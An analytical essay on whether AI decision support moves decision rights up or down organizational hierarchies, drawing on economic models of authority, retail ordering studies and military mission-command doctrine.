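# Does AI Decision Support Centralize Control in Organizations?

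## What it means for a decision to be centralized

Centralizing a decision means moving the right to make it to a higher level of the organization, such as from a shop to its head office or from a captain in the field to a general's staff. The opposite is delegated judgment, which leaves the decision to the person closest to it and gives that person a goal and limits but no detailed instructions. Almost every large organization does both, and the argument is over which decisions to centralize.

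Artificial intelligence has reopened that argument. An AI decision support system is software that uses AI to gather data, make predictions or propose options for a human who still formally makes the decision. A retailer might use one to forecast demand, and an army might use one to sort drone footage or compare plans of attack. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, military commanders are especially interested in using these systems to run campaigns, where they must absorb a lot of information quickly.

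People disagree about whether AI decision support moves decisions up a hierarchy, partly because the same capability can help people at the top or the bottom. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, an article in The Defence Horizon Journal, describes both possibilities. Senior officers with a near-complete picture of the battlefield may be tempted to direct every tactical action from one hub, while software built into sensors and vehicles may let a small unit do its own analysis without help from above. People also disagree because they use the word "control" to mean several different things.

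### Decision rights, formal and real

The basic unit of analysis is the decision right, the recognized authority to make a particular choice and have it carried out. Jensen and Meckling (1992) point out in *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure* that people inside a firm usually cannot sell their decision rights. A machine operator, for example, may run and maintain a machine but may not sell it and keep the money. So no market moves decision rights to the people best placed to use them, and the firm has to assign them by its own rules.

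Jensen and Meckling see two ways to bring a decision together with the knowledge it needs: send the knowledge to whoever holds the right to decide, or give that right to whoever holds the knowledge. The choice depends on how hard the knowledge is to transfer. Sales totals are easy to transfer, but local knowledge is hard. Local knowledge is what people on the spot know and headquarters does not, including skills they cannot easily put into words. Often nobody can tell in advance which part of it will matter, so the choice has to account for the effort of transferring all of it.

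However, a person can hold the right to make a decision without controlling the outcome. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority, and they attribute the gap between the two to information. In their model, a superior can always overrule her subordinate. But if she knows little about the matter and they want roughly similar things, overruling him risks picking something worse, so she approves what he proposes, which gives him real authority without formal authority.

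In the model, a superior and a subordinate are looking for a project to carry out. The superior learns what each project is worth with probability *p* and the subordinate with probability *q*, and either can raise their own probability through effort. If the superior holds the formal right to decide and is informed, she picks her own favorite, which may or may not be the subordinate's as well. The subordinate has real authority, meaning that his proposal decides the outcome, only when he is informed and she is not, which has probability (1 − *p*)*q*. With *p* at 0.2 and *q* at 0.8, that is 64 percent of the time. If *p* rises to 0.7, as it might with better data flowing to headquarters, the figure drops to 24 percent, although no rule has changed. In the model it then drops further, because the subordinate has less reason to inform himself when his proposal is less likely to count. He adds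 effort only until (1 − *p*)*b*, his private benefit *b* multiplied by the chance that the superior is uninformed, equals the burden of a little more effort.

The reverse case, in which the subordinate holds the formal right to decide, matters more for AI decision support. If he is informed, he does as he likes. If he is uninformed and headquarters is informed, he adopts whatever headquarters suggests. This happens with probability (1 − *q*)*p*, where *q* is the probability that he is informed and *p* is the probability that headquarters is. With *q* at 0.8 and *p* at 0.5, he adopts headquarters' suggestion in 10 percent of cases. If he stops studying the matter himself and *q* falls to 0.2, while headquarters gets better at it and *p* rises to 0.9, he adopts its suggestion in 72 percent of cases. He still signs every order and keeps his formal authority, but he has lost most of his real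 authority.

Aghion and Tirole's model describes people, so treating a forecast as the informed party stretches it somewhat. In the model, a subordinate follows a suggestion because the other party knows more. Software users may also follow a suggestion because of automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output without checking it, which CSET considers a particular danger under stress. Real authority can then pass to whoever built the system, even when the system is wrong.

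Some conditions instead give subordinates real authority, regardless of the rules. Aghion and Tirole identify urgent decisions, an overloaded superior, and a wide span of control (the number of subordinates one manager directs).

### Choices, rules and systems

"Control" can mean making the individual choice, setting the rule or threshold that governs many choices, or building the system that frames them. A bank may let a loan officer accept or refuse each applicant, while its credit committee sets the minimum score for a loan and a data team chooses what counts toward the score. The officer and the committee could disagree about whether lending at this bank is centralized, and both be right. Fama and Jensen make the related point that, in organizations generally, different people can be responsible for different steps of one decision process.

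A store manager's stock order shows how parts of a decision can be centralized separately. Suppose the store sells about 40 cases of a certain wine a week, and the manager knows that a street festival will fill the neighborhood on Saturday. At first the manager decides alone and orders 60 cases. Then headquarters introduces a forecasting program. The program predicts 40 because it has no record of the festival, and the manager still orders 60. Next, headquarters requires approval for any departure from the forecast, so the manager must write to a regional office and wait. Finally, headquarters places the order itself, for 40 cases.

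| Stage | Who chooses this order | Who sets the rule on departures | Who builds the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager alone | Manager | No rule | No software |
| Forecast as advice | Manager | No rule | Headquarters |
| Approval to depart | Manager at 40 cases, regional office at any other number | Headquarters | Headquarters |
| Headquarters orders | Headquarters | Headquarters | Headquarters |

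The software is the same in the last three stages, so someone who knew only that the chain had bought a forecasting program could not tell which of the three it was in. Even the advice stage is ambiguous, because a manager who has stopped thinking about demand will order the suggested 40 every week while keeping all the job's original authority.

The approval stage could also take a milder form. Aghion and Tirole compare prior approval with an arrangement in which the subordinate acts first and the superior can stop him afterwards, at a cost, so she intervenes only when the loss is large. A head office that let the 60 cases go out and queried them later would leave the manager with much more control than one that held the order for approval.

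*Decentralized Decision-Making in Retail Chains* (Aguirregabiria and Guiton, 2023) examines daily records from October 2011 to October 2013 at the Liquor Control Board of Ontario, a province-owned retail chain. The chain was then at the advice stage: headquarters sent Suggested Order Quantities, calculated from the previous week's sales and seasonal factors, and the managers of its 634 stores decided when and how much to order. The managers' ordering habits varied widely. Store size, location and other observable features explained less than half of the variation, and part of the rest was associated with the managers' education and experience.

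Aguirregabiria and Guiton then simulated the last stage, with headquarters placing every order. Ordering and storage costs fell by 23 percent on average but by only 3.7 percent in the median store, so a minority of stores accounted for much of the saving. Annual profit rose by just 2 percent, or $34 million, because headquarters would have been using week-old information, while the managers had more recent information. These results depend heavily on two assumptions. The first is the week's delay, which a faster data system could shorten. The second is that the unexplained differences between managers were misjudgments of cost. If some of them reflected real knowledge of the store, centralizing would gain less than simulated. The estimates in *Decentralized Decision-Making in Retail Chains* support a hybrid that keeps some decisions local under central control.

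### Mission command and the Air Force formula

Armed forces have written extensively about delegated judgment under the name of mission command, in which superiors state the purpose and limits of a task and subordinates choose how to carry it out. The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019) traces the doctrine to Prussian reforms after Napoleon beat Prussia at Jena. The reformers concluded that commanders in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. Under the resulting method, *Auftragstaktik*, a commander gave subordinates a clear goal, resources and a time frame, and they made the plan. They could depart from earlier orders if the situation called for it.

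The doctrine gives subordinates more freedom in some situations than in others. According to the U.S. Army, a river crossing that many units must time together needs tighter control than a pursuit. A commander can delegate authority but stays responsible for what subordinates do with it, so every commander has an ongoing reason to monitor them closely.

NATO's definition of mission command pairs centralized intent with decentralized execution. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* objects that this definition is empty if subordinates may only execute, because execution is decentralized even in the Russian army, the usual example of rigid command. Mission command requires that subordinates also make decisions.

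The U.S. Air Force long used a different formula, "centralized control and decentralized execution." Its *Volume 1 Basic Doctrine* (2015) argues that one air commander should set priorities for the use of aircraft because they are few, in high demand, and able to move quickly across a whole theater of war. Before 1943, ground commanders each controlled their own share of air power, which the Air Force came to regard as a mistake. Under the formula, the air commander assigns missions and the flying units work out the details and tactics.

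The same text includes a warning about the "thousand mile screwdriver," the use of modern communications to adjust a distant unit's actions from headquarters. The person furthest forward usually has the best information on the immediate situation, and a commander who gets used to constant correction may be unable to act when the link fails. The Air Force did allow an exception for redirecting a flight to an urgent, high-value target, when headquarters may know things the crew does not and can then do much of the planning itself.

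In 2021, the U.S. Air Force changed its formula for command to "centralized command, distributed control, and decentralized execution." It had used the previous formula for more than 45 years, according to the Mitchell Institute's *Applying Centralized Command, Distributed Control, and Decentralized Execution to Modern Air Operations* (2023). Mulgund's *Evolving the Command and Control of Airpower* attributes the change to the risk that a strong opponent could attack command centers and cut off the units that depend on them. The Air Force's *Command and Control* (2025) distinguishes distributed control from decentralized execution. A mission commander who leads a group of aircraft on the air commander's authority is an example of decentralized execution. Distributed control goes further by giving a subordinate commander the authority to plan, prepare, execute and assess operations.

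Military doctrine is weak evidence of how decisions are made in practice. The U.S. Air Force concedes that it still prefers control through the theater's air operations center and distributes control only under certain conditions. The Strategy Bridge's *U.S. Army Mission Command at a Crossroads* (2019) described an increasingly detailed style of command in the Army that contradicted its official philosophy. The Mitchell Institute's *Distributed Judgment* (2026) finds that the principle of placing authority at the point of action is still not fully realized.

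### How researchers measure centralization

Economists mostly measure centralization with surveys. *The distinct effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on firm organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2009) measured the autonomy of workers and plant managers, along with spans of control, in firms in the United States and seven European countries. Surveys like this allow comparison across countries and industries, but they record how managers see their jobs. A manager who always accepts head office's recommendation may honestly report full autonomy.

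A more objective measure of centralization is the largest sum a manager can spend without approval. But it measures only formal authority over one type of decision, and head office can take over the choice of suppliers or products without changing the limit.

The military counterpart is target approval authority, the rank or office whose consent a strike requires. If the required consent moves from a general to a colonel, formal authority has moved down. But the rank alone does not show how analysts came to propose the target, or whether the colonel had time to do more than sign. A colonel without that time would resemble Aghion and Tirole's overloaded superior, who approves nearly everything but controls very little of it.

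Where software makes recommendations, researchers can count how often people override them. These counts come closer to measuring real authority than the other measures do, but they are hard to interpret because people override for different reasons. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* covers 19,417 combinations of item and store in a supermarket chain, where managers consistently modified the automated advice. They may have had information the system lacked, or incentives that differed from its aim of minimizing cost. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), a field experiment, points to behavioral bias, since managers put off orders when the algorithm recommended ordering and rushed to order when it did not. Outside pressure is another cause. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance* describes managers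 who gave in to independent store owners at the expense of the forecast.

Overrides can still raise profits. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* reports an experiment in which a spare-parts chain earned 4.92 percent more profit on average when its merchants could adjust the forecasts going into an inventory algorithm than it did from automation alone. A high override rate can therefore reflect either good or bad local judgment. A low rate may mean that the forecast is excellent, or only that overriding it requires a form and a phone call.

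There are three views on how AI decision support affects who makes decisions. The first is that it moves decisions up, because headquarters can now see and predict much of what only local staff used to know. The second is that it moves decisions down, because it helps local staff handle more cases themselves and pass only the hard ones up, an arrangement called management by exception. The third is that the technology has little effect, and that law, trust, career incentives and fear of blame determine who decides.

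## The case that AI moves decisions up

The best-known argument for leaving decisions to people on the spot began as an argument against central planning. In the 1930s the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner held that a planning board with enough information could set prices and production targets for an entire economy. Hayek (1945) replied in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that no board could have enough information, because much of what it needed existed only in fragments in different people's minds.

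Hayek had in mind knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place" more than scientific knowledge. A shipper makes a living from knowing which steamers will sail half empty, and an estate agent from knowing about temporary opportunities. This knowledge matters because conditions change every day. Hayek thought economists underrated it because they worked with totals, which are much steadier than the details behind them. Totals also cannot give a central planner this knowledge, because statisticians produce them by lumping together items that differ in location or quality, and the decision may depend on those differences. A planner who has only statistics must therefore leave such decisions to the "man on the spot."

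But Hayek's conclusion depends on whether it is easier to give one authority all the dispersed knowledge or to give individuals the extra knowledge they need to fit their plans together. He thought the second was easier because prices convey much of that extra knowledge. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users economize without knowing why. Prices convey little of it inside a firm or an army, where someone at the center usually has to coordinate. If sending local knowledge to the center also became easy, Hayek's reasoning would no longer favor the man on the spot.

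### Local knowledge that can travel

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) expect "transformative AI" to favor centralized decision-making by making local knowledge transferable and letting headquarters process more of it. They use the term for systems that can do all the cognitive work humans can.

Their model concerns who should own assets when contracts cannot cover everything. Suppose a café manager can put effort into learning what her neighborhood likes to eat. No contract can specify that effort, so she puts in only as much as her expected share of the proceeds justifies. Her share is larger if she could leave the company and still run a profitable café, which requires owning the store and the ovens.

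If local knowledge did not matter, central ownership would have an advantage because headquarters could coordinate the cafés' choices and would need fewer lines of communication. Ten cafés need 10 links if they deal only with headquarters, but 90 if each deals with every other, counting each direction separately. Central ownership would then be better if the gain from coordination were large compared with what managers could achieve alone.

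Hayek's argument corresponds to the case in the model where the ovens are useless without knowledge that only the managers have. Owning all the ovens then gives headquarters no more reason to invest, because each oven still needs its own manager. It also takes away the managers' fallback, so they put in less effort. Local ownership is therefore better, however much the cafés could gain from coordination.

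Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI overturns that result by turning what the manager knows into data or a trained model that headquarters can own. Headquarters can then own both the knowledge and the oven, so the gain from coordination again counts in favor of centralizing.

*The Centralization of Information and Authority in the Digital Economy* (Brynjolfsson and Benzell, 2018) gives an example of who benefits. A wholesaler and a retailer both put effort into sales, and revenue is the square root of the product of their efforts. As long as only the retailer understands local demand, they split the revenue equally. Each gets only half the benefit of any extra effort, so both put in less than the efficient amount. Once the wholesaler can predict local demand herself, she stops bargaining, hires the retailer at cost and sets both efforts at the efficient level.

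| | Retailer holds the knowledge | Wholesaler holds the knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | 8 | 16 |
| Total surplus after the cost of effort | 6 | 8 |
| Wholesaler's surplus | 3 | 8 |
| Retailer's surplus | 3 | 0 |

*Figures in thirty-seconds of a unit of revenue.*

The retailer works twice as hard for the same revenue. Total surplus grows by a third, but this depends on the extra assumption that once the wholesaler has the data, she can also specify the retailer's effort in a contract.

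How much local knowledge AI can transfer is an empirical question. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe three ways AI can transfer this knowledge: digitizing written records, learning skills from recorded behavior, and finding patterns that no person could have listed, such as signs of fraud. Learning from behavior matters most for the argument because people often cannot explain their own skills.

Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested this route on math tutoring in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*. They started with 700 real conversations with children in first to fifth grade, each ending with a student's mistake, and expert teachers' written responses to those mistakes. They gave a language model, GPT-4o, examples and had it write down the steps the experts seemed to follow. They then asked people with no experience of math tutoring to respond to similar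 mistakes. Some received the model's steps, some a guide based on interviews with expert tutors, and some no guidance. The model's steps narrowed the gap between novices and experts more than the interview-based guide did.

So headquarters can acquire some skills that experts cannot put into words, if it has records of those experts at work. But the experiment concerned know-how, which changes slowly. Hayek's main examples were temporary circumstances, and headquarters cannot learn about next Saturday's street festival from records of past behavior. It needs a sensor, a fresh data feed or a person to report it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think that detailed sales data, such as Walmart's, already supply many facts that only a shopkeeper once knew. That is plausible for facts that affect sales early enough to act on, but the festival would appear in the data too late for the store to stock enough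 wine.

### How much headquarters can process

Transferable knowledge is of little use to a headquarters that cannot keep up with it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore add a limit on processing, which gives their model four quantities:

- *N* is the number of local units.
- *K* is the number of units that headquarters can process.
- λ, the coordination gain, is the factor by which a manager's extra effort becomes more valuable when headquarters directs several units together.
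- α, local autonomy, runs from 0 to 1. It compares what a manager's extra effort is worth when she works alone with what it is worth when she and headquarters work together on her unit.

If all the units are alike, centralized ownership yields more than local ownership whenever

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

With ten units and α at 0.2, the bracket is about 1.24, and the threshold depends on how many of those units headquarters can process.

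| Units headquarters can process (*K*) | Coordination gain must exceed | Does a gain of 1.5 pass? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.11 | No |
| 8 | 1.56 | No |
| 9 | 1.38 | Yes |
| 10 | 1.24 | Yes |

The business is the same across the rows, including the value of coordination and the managers' ability, but a better-equipped headquarters can be enough to favor central ownership.

The formula adds up the managers' incentives. The model divides the proceeds by the Shapley value, which pays each party the average of what it adds across all the orders in which the parties could join. Under local ownership, a manager's incentive has two parts. The first is the value of her effort in partnership with headquarters, weighted by (*N* − 1)/(2(*N* + 1)). The second is the value of her effort alone, weighted by one half because headquarters joins after her in half of the possible orders. Central ownership removes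 the second part for every unit, multiplies the first by λ for the *K* units that headquarters can process, and removes it for the rest. With ten units, the partnership weight is about 0.41 and the second part is 0.10, so the managers' incentives under local ownership add up to 10 × (0.41 + 0.10), or about 5.1. Under central ownership with λ = 1.5, they add up to about 2.5 if headquarters can process four units and about 6.1 if it can process all ten.

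Exceeding the threshold is sufficient but not necessary for central ownership to yield more than local ownership. Central ownership may still yield more below the threshold, because the formula leaves out the extra effort that headquarters has reason to make when it owns everything. A gain of 1.5 with *K* at 4 is below the threshold, but that doesn't prove that local ownership is better.

The test also compares only two extremes, in which headquarters owns every unit or none. A real headquarters that could process four units might take over those four and leave the other six alone. In slides for a 2025 talk on the same work, Hitzig and Brynjolfsson describe this more gradual process, in which more knowledge moves to the center as *K* rises.

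The threshold also rises when managers can do more on their own. With α at 0.5, it is 1.61 even if headquarters can process all ten units, so a gain of 1.5 is no longer enough. Centralization is therefore better in the model only if AI helps headquarters more than it helps the managers. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's evidence on this point is mostly about capacity. They note that by 2025 language models could read hundreds of pages or more at once and retrieve relevant facts from much larger collections. But in the model, "processing" a unit means obtaining the full coordination gain from it, which takes more than reading its reports.

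### Leaders who can watch and will take the blame

Headquarters may also take over decisions that it makes no better than the people below would. *Tactical Generals* (Singer, 2009) describes a four-star general who spent two hours watching a live drone feed of a compound, ordered a strike and then chose the size of the bomb, all decisions that junior officers normally make. He reasoned that he would be accountable if the strike went wrong, so he should make sure it went exactly as he wanted if the technology allowed it.

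Singer calls a senior commander who uses technology to make decisions that once belonged several ranks lower a "tactical general." When commanders could not see a distant skirmish, they had little choice but to trust their subordinates, even though they would take the blame if it went badly. A commander who can see the skirmish and reach the people involved may later have to defend a decision to stay out. AI could add to this pressure to intervene, because a system that flags a problem to headquarters also leaves a record that headquarters knew about it.

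This mechanism can operate even when the general knows no more than his subordinates. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an uninformed superior accepts her subordinate's proposal, but Singer's generals often wrongly believed they knew enough. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, General Tommy Franks looked at an electronic map that showed no Iraqi units near several American ones, concluded that the Americans were idle, and berated his land commander. The Americans were actually in one of the hardest fights of the invasion, against irregular groups too small to appear on the map. Like the statistics Hayek criticized, the map left out details that mattered.

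Singer's other cases come mostly from interviews. During one battle in Iraq, four generals sent a battalion commander instructions on where to put his units. A special forces captain had a brigadier general, four levels above him, directing the positions of individual soldiers. Singer also finds the pattern in the Crimean War, where generals in England began sending daily plans to the front once the telegraph reached it. Defense One (2017) asserted more broadly that every improvement in information technology has led to more centralized control, in business as well as war.

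That generalization is too strong. Singer himself notes that a 20-year-old corporal can now call in the kind of air strike that a 40-year-old colonel used to direct. Breaking Defense (2017) reported that networks and drones linked American units in Iraq and Afghanistan to higher command, and that fear of civilian casualties led commanders to impose strict rules of engagement. Yet many junior leaders there still had room for initiative, from calling in air support to negotiating with village elders. Commanders also don't always intervene in the operations they watch. According to AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, one commander kept watching live video of an operation after he had delegated all his authority over it.

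Interviews also cannot show how common tactical generals are. Lamb (2020), in *The Micromanagement Myth and Mission Command*, reviewed American military operations since World War II and concluded that too little oversight had done far more harm than too much. Lamb was writing mainly about civilian leaders, so the finding does not directly contradict Singer's account of generals. But Lamb also argues that in Iraq, senior Army officers' reluctance to impose tactics on brigade commanders kept successful methods from spreading. Lamb would have leaders override subordinates only when a wider view shows them a danger to the whole enterprise. This supports centralizing decisions where the coordination gain is high, but it does not support having a general choose which bomb to use.

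Time is the main limit on tactical generals. The general who spent two hours on one compound could not have done the same for ten in a day, and Singer asks who was doing the general's own job in the meantime. Singer also quotes an Air Force officer whose information could have saved lives but "sat in someone's e-mail queue for six hours." Another officer, who planned air strikes, received a three-inch folder of intelligence every morning and could only skim it. These are limits on *K* in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's sense. If AI reduced a two-hour review to ten minutes, the general could intervene in many more strikes, whether or not this improved them. The economic and behavioral arguments therefore reinforce each other, because AI gives headquarters a better reason to make decisions and also makes it easier for headquarters to intervene without a good reason.

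General Mark Milley, then the U.S. Army's chief of staff, proposed that leaders accept some failure to avoid micromanagement. Nextgov (2017) observed that this is "easier said than done" in the information age. A leader can sincerely adopt Milley's advice and still intervene when the next failure would be visible and he would be held responsible for it.

### From owning assets to giving orders

The economic argument is weakest when it is extended from ownership to authority. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, a café manager works harder when she owns the café because she could leave and take it with her. That incentive doesn't apply to a battalion commander, who cannot take the battalion with him. Most store managers don't own their stores either, so in an ordinary retail chain the assets are already centrally owned, and the open question is how much discretion the managers have.

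Jensen and Meckling's principle that decisions and knowledge should be in the same place applies to armies as well as firms, and AI that makes knowledge easier to send weakens one reason for delegating. Armies also gain from coordination, more in a river crossing than in a pursuit. But the formula's threshold depends on how the parties bargain over proceeds, which soldiers do not do, so it cannot be used to determine how good an army's data must be before a general should decide for a captain.

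Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less autonomy for local managers, but most of their data concern firm size and industry concentration. The four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from under 15 percent in the 1970s to over 40 percent. Single-location businesses' share of retail sales and employment fell from about half in 1977 to about a third in 2007. Across the private sector, the share of the four largest firms in an industry has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s, and firms that invest heavily in information technology have grown larger.

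These figures fit a model of ownership well. When a chain replaces an independent grocer, the store is no longer run by its owner. But the figures do not show who makes the decisions inside the chain. The Liquor Control Board of Ontario owned all its stores and still left the ordering to their managers. Concentration also has other possible causes, and most of the rise came before modern AI. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's evidence that managers lose autonomy comes mainly from retail cases, including Walmart and the cookie chain Mrs. Fields. They call for research on whether firms that adopt AI go on to centralize decisions.

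### Rare cases, delay and law

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig discuss several limits to their argument, including that AI may handle common cases well but rare ones badly because it has few examples to learn from. Experienced radiologists, for instance, know many unusual conditions, where errors can be most dangerous. People also read faces and physical surroundings in ways that are hard to record. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig answer that AI will gather more data on rare cases and learn from fewer examples, so the human advantage will shrink. They add that the objection contradicts their premise that AI can do all human cognitive work.

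That answer is fair to the model, but it limits what the model implies for weaker AI systems. An organization whose AI handles ordinary cases well but rare ones poorly has reason to centralize only the ordinary cases. This limit may matter even more in war, where opponents try to create situations the other side has not seen.

Communication also limits centralization. Even if machines made every decision, some would have to be made locally because signals take time and links fail. Automated traders gain from being close to the exchange, and a rover on Mars cannot wait for instructions from Earth. Hitzig and Brynjolfsson reply that an economy with such exceptions could still be "vastly more centralized than today." They also cite early evidence that a single AI agent often does better than several working together. But that evidence concerns software design and is of little use for judging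 organizations whose members face different conditions and may lose contact.

Armed forces face a further communication problem that the economic model leaves out. CEPA, a policy institute, writes that enemies find and target command posts mainly through their radio and network traffic. A commander who keeps sending detailed orders may therefore give away a position. Central control can be dangerous even when the link is fast and reliable, and the danger grows with the amount of traffic.

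Law and public preference can also keep decisions local or human. Privacy rules may prevent a company from pooling its data, competition rules may stop it from growing, and licensing rules may require a pilot or physician to stay in charge. People may want a human judge to pass sentence. Hitzig and Brynjolfsson accept this but regard it as a matter for politics and law more than economics. Their claim about efficiency can therefore stand, but predicting what organizations will do requires considering the law as well. Acemoglu (2023) also objects to centralization for reasons other than efficiency. He argues that even if AI could match the market's calculations, concentrating so much power in a central authority would be a major concern.

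The economist Avi Goldfarb argues in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that AI might also transfer knowledge from headquarters to local staff. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that this could make decentralization feasible where it was not before, but maintain that the center keeps its advantage where units depend heavily on one another and can do little alone. The disagreement is then about how common such organizations are, and the model's values for λ and α are assumed rather than measured.

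### Whether centralization would last

A headquarters that takes over local decisions still needs someone to keep learning about local conditions. One of Singer's interviewees, a former drone squadron commander, worried that lieutenants who grow up believing the people at headquarters are smarter would become colonels and generals without having made decisions of their own.

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar's *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (2026) models a similar danger for society as a whole. People who study a problem for their own purposes also add to the general knowledge that others use, as MIT Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) explains. If AI advice becomes accurate enough, and people respond by making much less effort to learn, general knowledge can eventually disappear even though the personalized advice remains good. The model does not concern hierarchies,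 but staff who follow a firm's central recommendations would have the same incentive to make less effort to learn. Central decisions would then get worse as conditions changed, and returning them to local staff would get harder because the staff would have lost the knowledge to make them.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig do not expect control to centralize steadily. They accept that local decisions may have the advantage in periods of turbulence or innovation, when reacting fast to local information is especially valuable. In the abstract of their September 2025 draft, they write that powerful AI "shifts" the best location of control. The abstract for the published book uses "can shift" instead and mentions choices that may still favor decentralization.

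*Artificial Intelligence and Job Design* (Shirangi and Pittinsky, 2026) proposes a sequence in which centralization may be only a phase. In this framework, a firm first automates routine tasks without changing who decides. It then pools its data and moves decisions up, which reduces employees' autonomy. As AI becomes part of ordinary work, the firm may either keep decisions at the top or use AI to support local decisions again, usually after retraining its staff. Shirangi and Pittinsky expect the firm's culture, competitors, strategy and workforce to influence which path it takes. Their propositions are theoretical, and the paper presents no new data.

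## The case that AI moves decisions down

Every question a subordinate sends up takes some of a manager's limited time. AI could help managers answer faster, so that headquarters could handle more decisions. But it could also help subordinates answer their own questions, and more decisions would then stay with them.

Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production*, explains how a firm divides problems between production workers and specialists. Learning to solve a problem takes time and effort, and so does finding someone who already can. Workers therefore learn to solve the most common problems and pass the rest to specialists, an arrangement called management by exception. If workers learned to solve the rare problems instead, they would have to pass up more questions.

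Bloom and colleagues use a simplified version with two layers. Workers solve a share *F* of the problems they meet and pass up the rest, and each question takes a manager time *h*. One manager can then serve 1/(*h*(1 − *F*)) workers. Suppose each worker meets one problem a day and each question takes a tenth of the manager's day (*h* = 0.1). If workers solve 80 percent of their problems, each asks a question every five days on average, and the manager can serve 50 of them. If they learn to solve 90 percent, each passes up half as many problems, and the manager can serve 100.

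Faster communication can instead move decisions up to the manager. A better link that cut *h* to 0.05 would also let the manager serve 100 workers, as long as they still solved 80 percent of their problems themselves. But in the model, a firm trains its workers until teaching them one more kind of problem would cost as much as the manager's saved time is worth. When questions take less time, training saves less of the manager's time, so the firm trains its workers less and they ask more. The manager then gets more questions but answers each one faster, so the span of control could grow or shrink.

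How much the workers' knowledge falls depends on how common the remaining problems are. The table assumes that each extra week of training removes the same fraction of the questions a worker still has.

| Situation | Problems workers solve | Manager's time per question | Workers per manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 0.1 day | 50 |
| Learning costs half as much | 90% | 0.1 day | 100 |
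| Questions take half as long, training unchanged | 80% | 0.05 day | 100 |
| Questions take half as long, firm trains less | 60% | 0.05 day | 50 |

The manager has 50 workers in both the first and last rows, but twice as many problems reach the manager in the last. So researchers cannot infer delegation from the span of control alone. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026), which models AI's effect on hierarchies, similarly cautions that its measures of span and levels describe an organization's structure and do not show who holds decision rights.

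### Which kind of technology AI is

Bloom and colleagues illustrate the two effects with nurses and ambassadors. Easy access to information lets nurses diagnose many complaints that once needed a physician. Easy communication has taken decisions away from ambassadors, who a century ago could settle matters of war and peace because asking their governments took too long. The theory predicts that information technology decentralizes decisions and communication technology centralizes them, which is broadly what Bloom and colleagues found in manufacturing firms.

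An AI diagnostic program on a nurse's tablet raises *F*, while an AI program that condenses field reports for a general lowers *h*. AI can also take over the work itself, which moves decisions neither up nor down. In Bloom and colleagues' extension of the model to automation, a machine takes over the worker's most routine tasks and the manager's share stays the same. If a worker handles 80 of 100 kinds of problem and software takes over 30 of them, the worker still handles 50 and the manager still handles 20.

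Generative AI also makes mistakes that look like correct answers, so someone has to check its work. Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy*, add this to Garicano's model. They find that the effect depends on where a firm puts the AI:

- If AI does the workers' tasks, the firm hires fewer but more knowledgeable workers, who can catch its errors without asking an expert.
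- If AI extends what workers can do, the firm can hire less knowledgeable ones.
- If AI answers questions in the experts' place, or helps the experts answer faster, the firm can also hire less knowledgeable workers.

In all of these cases, the span of control narrows at first and widens only as the AI improves. When AI does the workers' tasks, the firm at first needs fewer workers but almost as many experts. In the other cases, the less knowledgeable workers initially send up more problems. So even a tool meant to help frontline workers could increase the number of decisions passed up the hierarchy, at least for a while. This result is theoretical, but it counts against the simple prediction that better tools let workers make more decisions.

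Garicano's theory also leaves out conflicts of interest, since its workers refer a problem to their superiors only when they cannot solve it themselves. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that theories of delegation based on such conflicts predict that any technology that better informs those at the top will increase centralization. If those theories are right, the nurse's new abilities would matter less than whether the hospital still wanted a physician to decide.

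### Knowledge that starts at headquarters

Goldfarb points out that in many franchises, headquarters has hard-to-explain skills in marketing and supply chains, while a manual already sets out many of the local decisions. This is the reverse of Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's café example, in which the manager knows things that headquarters does not. If AI can transfer headquarters' skills, a restaurant owner could forecast demand, manage stock and analyze customers without a large company's staff, and might not need the franchise. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, this would raise α, the value of what a manager can do alone, and so weaken the case for central ownership.

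AI also gives individuals abilities that once required a department. Goldfarb cites an experiment in which individuals with AI did as well in an innovation challenge as teams without it. Better coordination does not necessarily favor a single owner. Amazon's marketplace and Shopify, which hosts online stores, provide millions of small sellers with payments, logistics and analytics, while the sellers make their own business decisions.

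The third force is rapid diffusion. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of launch, and by late 2024 about 40 percent of American adults under 65 used generative AI. Goldfarb expects access to stay wide if several developers keep competing and regulators allow open models. If a few developers controlled access, they could centralize power through their platforms.

Like Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, these forces concern who owns a business more than who makes decisions inside it. An employed store manager with better tools may still need permission to depart from the forecast. Wide diffusion also matters less inside an organization where headquarters chooses the software. The platforms are a mixed case even for independent sellers. Sellers choose what to sell and at what price, but the platform controls the rules they follow and the analytics they use.

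Goldfarb does not assume that decentralization would be good. The same tools could help people carry out cyberattacks or spread misinformation, and highly personalized content could leave people with less information in common.

### AI that works and AI that advises

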